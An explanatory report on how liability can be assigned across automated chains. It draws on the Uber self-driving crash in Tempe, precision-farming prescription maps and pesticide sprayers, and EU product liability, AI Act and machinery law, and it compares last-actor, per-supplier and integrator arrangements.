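Uber relied on a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. A tablet showed the operator the route and the car's movement, but not the changing labels. The software gave no alert when it began the one-second pause. The first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had to brake fully at least two seconds before impact to stop in time.

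But the operator could have seen Herzberg, because the road had street lighting and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself.

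Uber had evidence that its human check was unreliable. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, even though it seldom reviewed the video from inside its cars. In autumn 2017, it cut the crew from two people to one. If a second operator had looked down just as often as the first, and independently, both would have been looking down at once only about 12% of the time. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also did the job of a safety manager.

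The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that a prosecutor found no criminal liability on Uber's part. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### Who holds which part of a farm decision

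At Uber, one company had chosen the sensors, software, brakes and operators. On a farm, those choices usually belong to several businesses. Van Boheemen, Riepma and Huijsmans (2022), in *Precision Agriculture and Crop Protection*, a report from Wageningen Plant Research in the Netherlands, distinguish five pesticide doses that can all differ in the same spraying job. The last column gives an example of what each party or component may be unable to check:

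| Dose | Where it comes from | What may be out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Advised dose | The pesticide's manufacturer | Conditions in this field |
| User dose | The grower, perhaps with an adviser | Differences within the field |
| Minimal effective dose | A decision model | Errors in the soil or weed map |
| Application dose | The instruction sent to the sprayer | Whether the sprayer can follow it |
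| Applied dose | The sprayer | Whether the instruction was right |

Someone also has to convert the model's doses into one that the sprayer can deliver. Suppose a model recommends doses between 1 and 2 litres per hectare for different places under one boom, but the sprayer can apply only one dose across its width. Choosing 2 litres treats every place adequately but wastes pesticide, while choosing 1 litre may leave weeds alive. If a software setting makes this choice, the agronomist who approved the model and the contractor who drives the sprayer may both be unaware of it.

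Different people may recommend the treatment, order the work and record it. Each might do their job properly and still be unable to explain a wrong dose. The positioning errors during the solar storm of 2024 involved even more parties, because the errors came from correction signals that farmers could not check from the cab.

Contracts may leave the loss with someone who could not have prevented it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. Suppliers of information can do the same, as in the Wageningen report, where a notice rules out liability for any adverse consequences of using its data. Such terms settle which party bears the loss, but they don't help the client or the reader find an error.

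### An outside check on the map

Van Boheemen and colleagues propose that someone outside the farm's chain should assess prescription maps, which they call task maps. Regulators currently decide whether to approve a pesticide by estimating how much would reach water, soil, wildlife, users and local residents if a grower treated a whole field at the advised dose. A precision sprayer may use much less. Their report gives reductions of roughly 10 to 40% for variable-rate spraying and more than 75% for some spot spraying.

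Under the proposal, a grower would submit the map for a particular job. An assessment system would combine it with public data about the surroundings and the sprayer's capabilities, then estimate the exposure. The grower could change the plan before spraying, for example by waiting for better weather. After spraying, the system could repeat the calculation with the as-applied record.

The map shows where the pesticide goes, which a total would not. Suppose two maps each assign the full dose to half of a 10-hectare field, one to the half beside a ditch and the other to the far half. Both use the same amount of pesticide, but spraying beside the ditch puts the water at much greater risk.

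The proposal is a useful model for checking a handoff because the assessor would see the instruction before the machine acts on it and would not depend on the software that produced it. But the assessor would check only the risk to people and the environment. A map that missed most of the weeds would lead to less spraying, so it might get an excellent assessment. The grower would still need a separate check of the map's accuracy.

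There are also practical obstacles. Manufacturers interpret the same file formats differently, and some machines reject ambiguous files. With a sprayer that detects weeds as it drives, there is no map to submit beforehand. The assessment after spraying depends on an accurate log, which the sprayers in the Danish dye tests did not produce. As of 2022, the researchers had not yet tested the idea on maps from real farms.

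### European law on products and AI

Under the European Union's new *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the injured person cannot show that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026, a date corrected by the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026).

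The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the whole product. A chart by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, describes this liability as joint and several. An injured person can therefore claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then try to recover a share from the others.

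The directive would probably not help a farmer who loses a crop to a faulty prescription. It covers death, injury and property damage, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work. A neighbour whose garden dies because a defective sprayer drifted off course would have a better chance of compensation. ActuIA points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand can likewise be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

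It is also uncertain whether a prescription map is a product. The directive excludes information from its definition of a product but includes files that make a machine produce an object, such as a 3D-printed part. A prescription map controls a machine but doesn't make it produce an object, so the map probably counts as information, although the software that made it is still a product.

The directive is clearer about connected services. A data service counts as a component of a machine if the machine needs its continuous supply of data to work and the manufacturer supplies or approves the service. A positioning service sold with a tractor could qualify. But a manufacturer does not become responsible for another company's service just by making a connection possible or recommending a brand. If a farmer connects a tractor to independent mapping software, there may therefore be no manufacturer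 responsible for the combination.

Under the directive, courts should consider how an inattentive user could foreseeably behave, and a warning cannot make a defective product safe. In a case like Tempe, a company could not escape liability just by telling a driver to watch the road. But the directive covers only products that companies have put on the market or into service, and Uber's car was still a test vehicle. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about harm that AI agents cause during testing.

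A separate AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have filled some of these gaps. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that a Green member wanted them to cover testing. A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough.

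The AI Act mainly sets duties that companies must meet before any harm occurs. European authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but its duties for high-risk systems start later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

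Article 25 of the Act assigns duties along the supply chain for high-risk systems. A company that puts its own name on a system, substantially modifies it or gives it a new high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The provider must also have written agreements in which component suppliers promise the information and technical access it needs. These agreements could specify what information each handoff must include. However, fertiliser advice is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so much of the farm chain falls outside these rules.

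The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers the safety of the machine itself. Software that performs a safety function can count as a safety component, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine can take on its manufacturer's duties. Drivers must be able to monitor a pesticide sprayer and stop it immediately, but this doesn't give them the evidence they need to recognise a wrong dose on the map.

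### Making the last actor responsible

One approach is to hold whoever takes the final action responsible for everything. An injured person then knows whom to sue without having to reconstruct the chain. The last actor also has the final chance to prevent harm and may know things that no earlier component does. For example, the Tempe operator could see the road, and the agronomist in the English wheat trials knew what the crop was for.

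The main weakness of holding the last actor responsible is that they may have no affordable way to find an upstream error. Suppose 1% of prescription maps contain a unit error that costs a farmer £10,000, an average loss of £100 per map. If checking a map costs the farmer £150, it is cheaper to accept the risk. The software company could add a check for £1 per map, but it has little financial reason to do so if the farmer bears every loss.

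### Making each supplier responsible for its component

If the software company had to pay for unit errors, it would have a strong reason to add the £1 check. The best argument for making each supplier answer for its own component is that the company that knows most about a fault pays for it. Suppliers would also have a reason to state the limits of their products and keep good records.

Some losses come from the combination of errors. Suppose a yield forecast and a soil test each raise a nitrogen rate by 20 kilograms per hectare above the best rate. Near the best rate, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the combined error of 40 kilograms costs four times as much as either error alone. If the suppliers of the forecast and the soil test each paid only for the loss their own error would have caused alone, the farmer would bear half the total loss.

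A chain can also fail when its suppliers' components work. In Tempe, Velodyne's lidar, a laser sensor, had detected Herzberg, and Volvo's emergency braking system was off. The fatal decisions were about how Uber used the sensor data and what it put in place of Volvo's system.

### Making one integrator responsible for the chain

An integrator is a company or person that combines the components and is responsible for the result. It can decide what information each handoff must include, test the whole chain, and compensate an injured person first, then recover money from a supplier at fault. Of the three arrangements, only this one gives somebody a direct reason to look for failures between components.

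Uber controlled nearly the whole chain but had nobody whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads, so naming an integrator is not enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this problem inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. This part of the code applies only to the most advanced models, which could pose the most serious risks, but an integrator of farm machinery could divide the work in a similar way.

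The main weakness is that many chains have no obvious integrator. A tractor manufacturer could take on the role, but it might then accept only its own maps and software, which would limit farmers' choices and make it harder for small suppliers to compete. If farmers combine the products themselves, they become the integrators but lack the means to test the software.

A mixed arrangement would suit many commercial chains better. The integrator would compensate injured people, each supplier would be responsible to the integrator for false statements about its component, and the last actor would be responsible for dangers it could reasonably see and stop. A farmer who assembles a chain could pay an adviser or dealer to act as the integrator, as long as the contract gives that person access to the suppliers' records and the authority to stop a job.

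Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent chooses its own tools as it works, because nobody knows the full chain of tools in advance. The company that deploys the agent could still limit it to approved tools whose suppliers have accepted written terms. If the company lets the agent use any tool it finds, the company should be responsible for that choice, since neither the toolmaker nor the person affected had any part in it.
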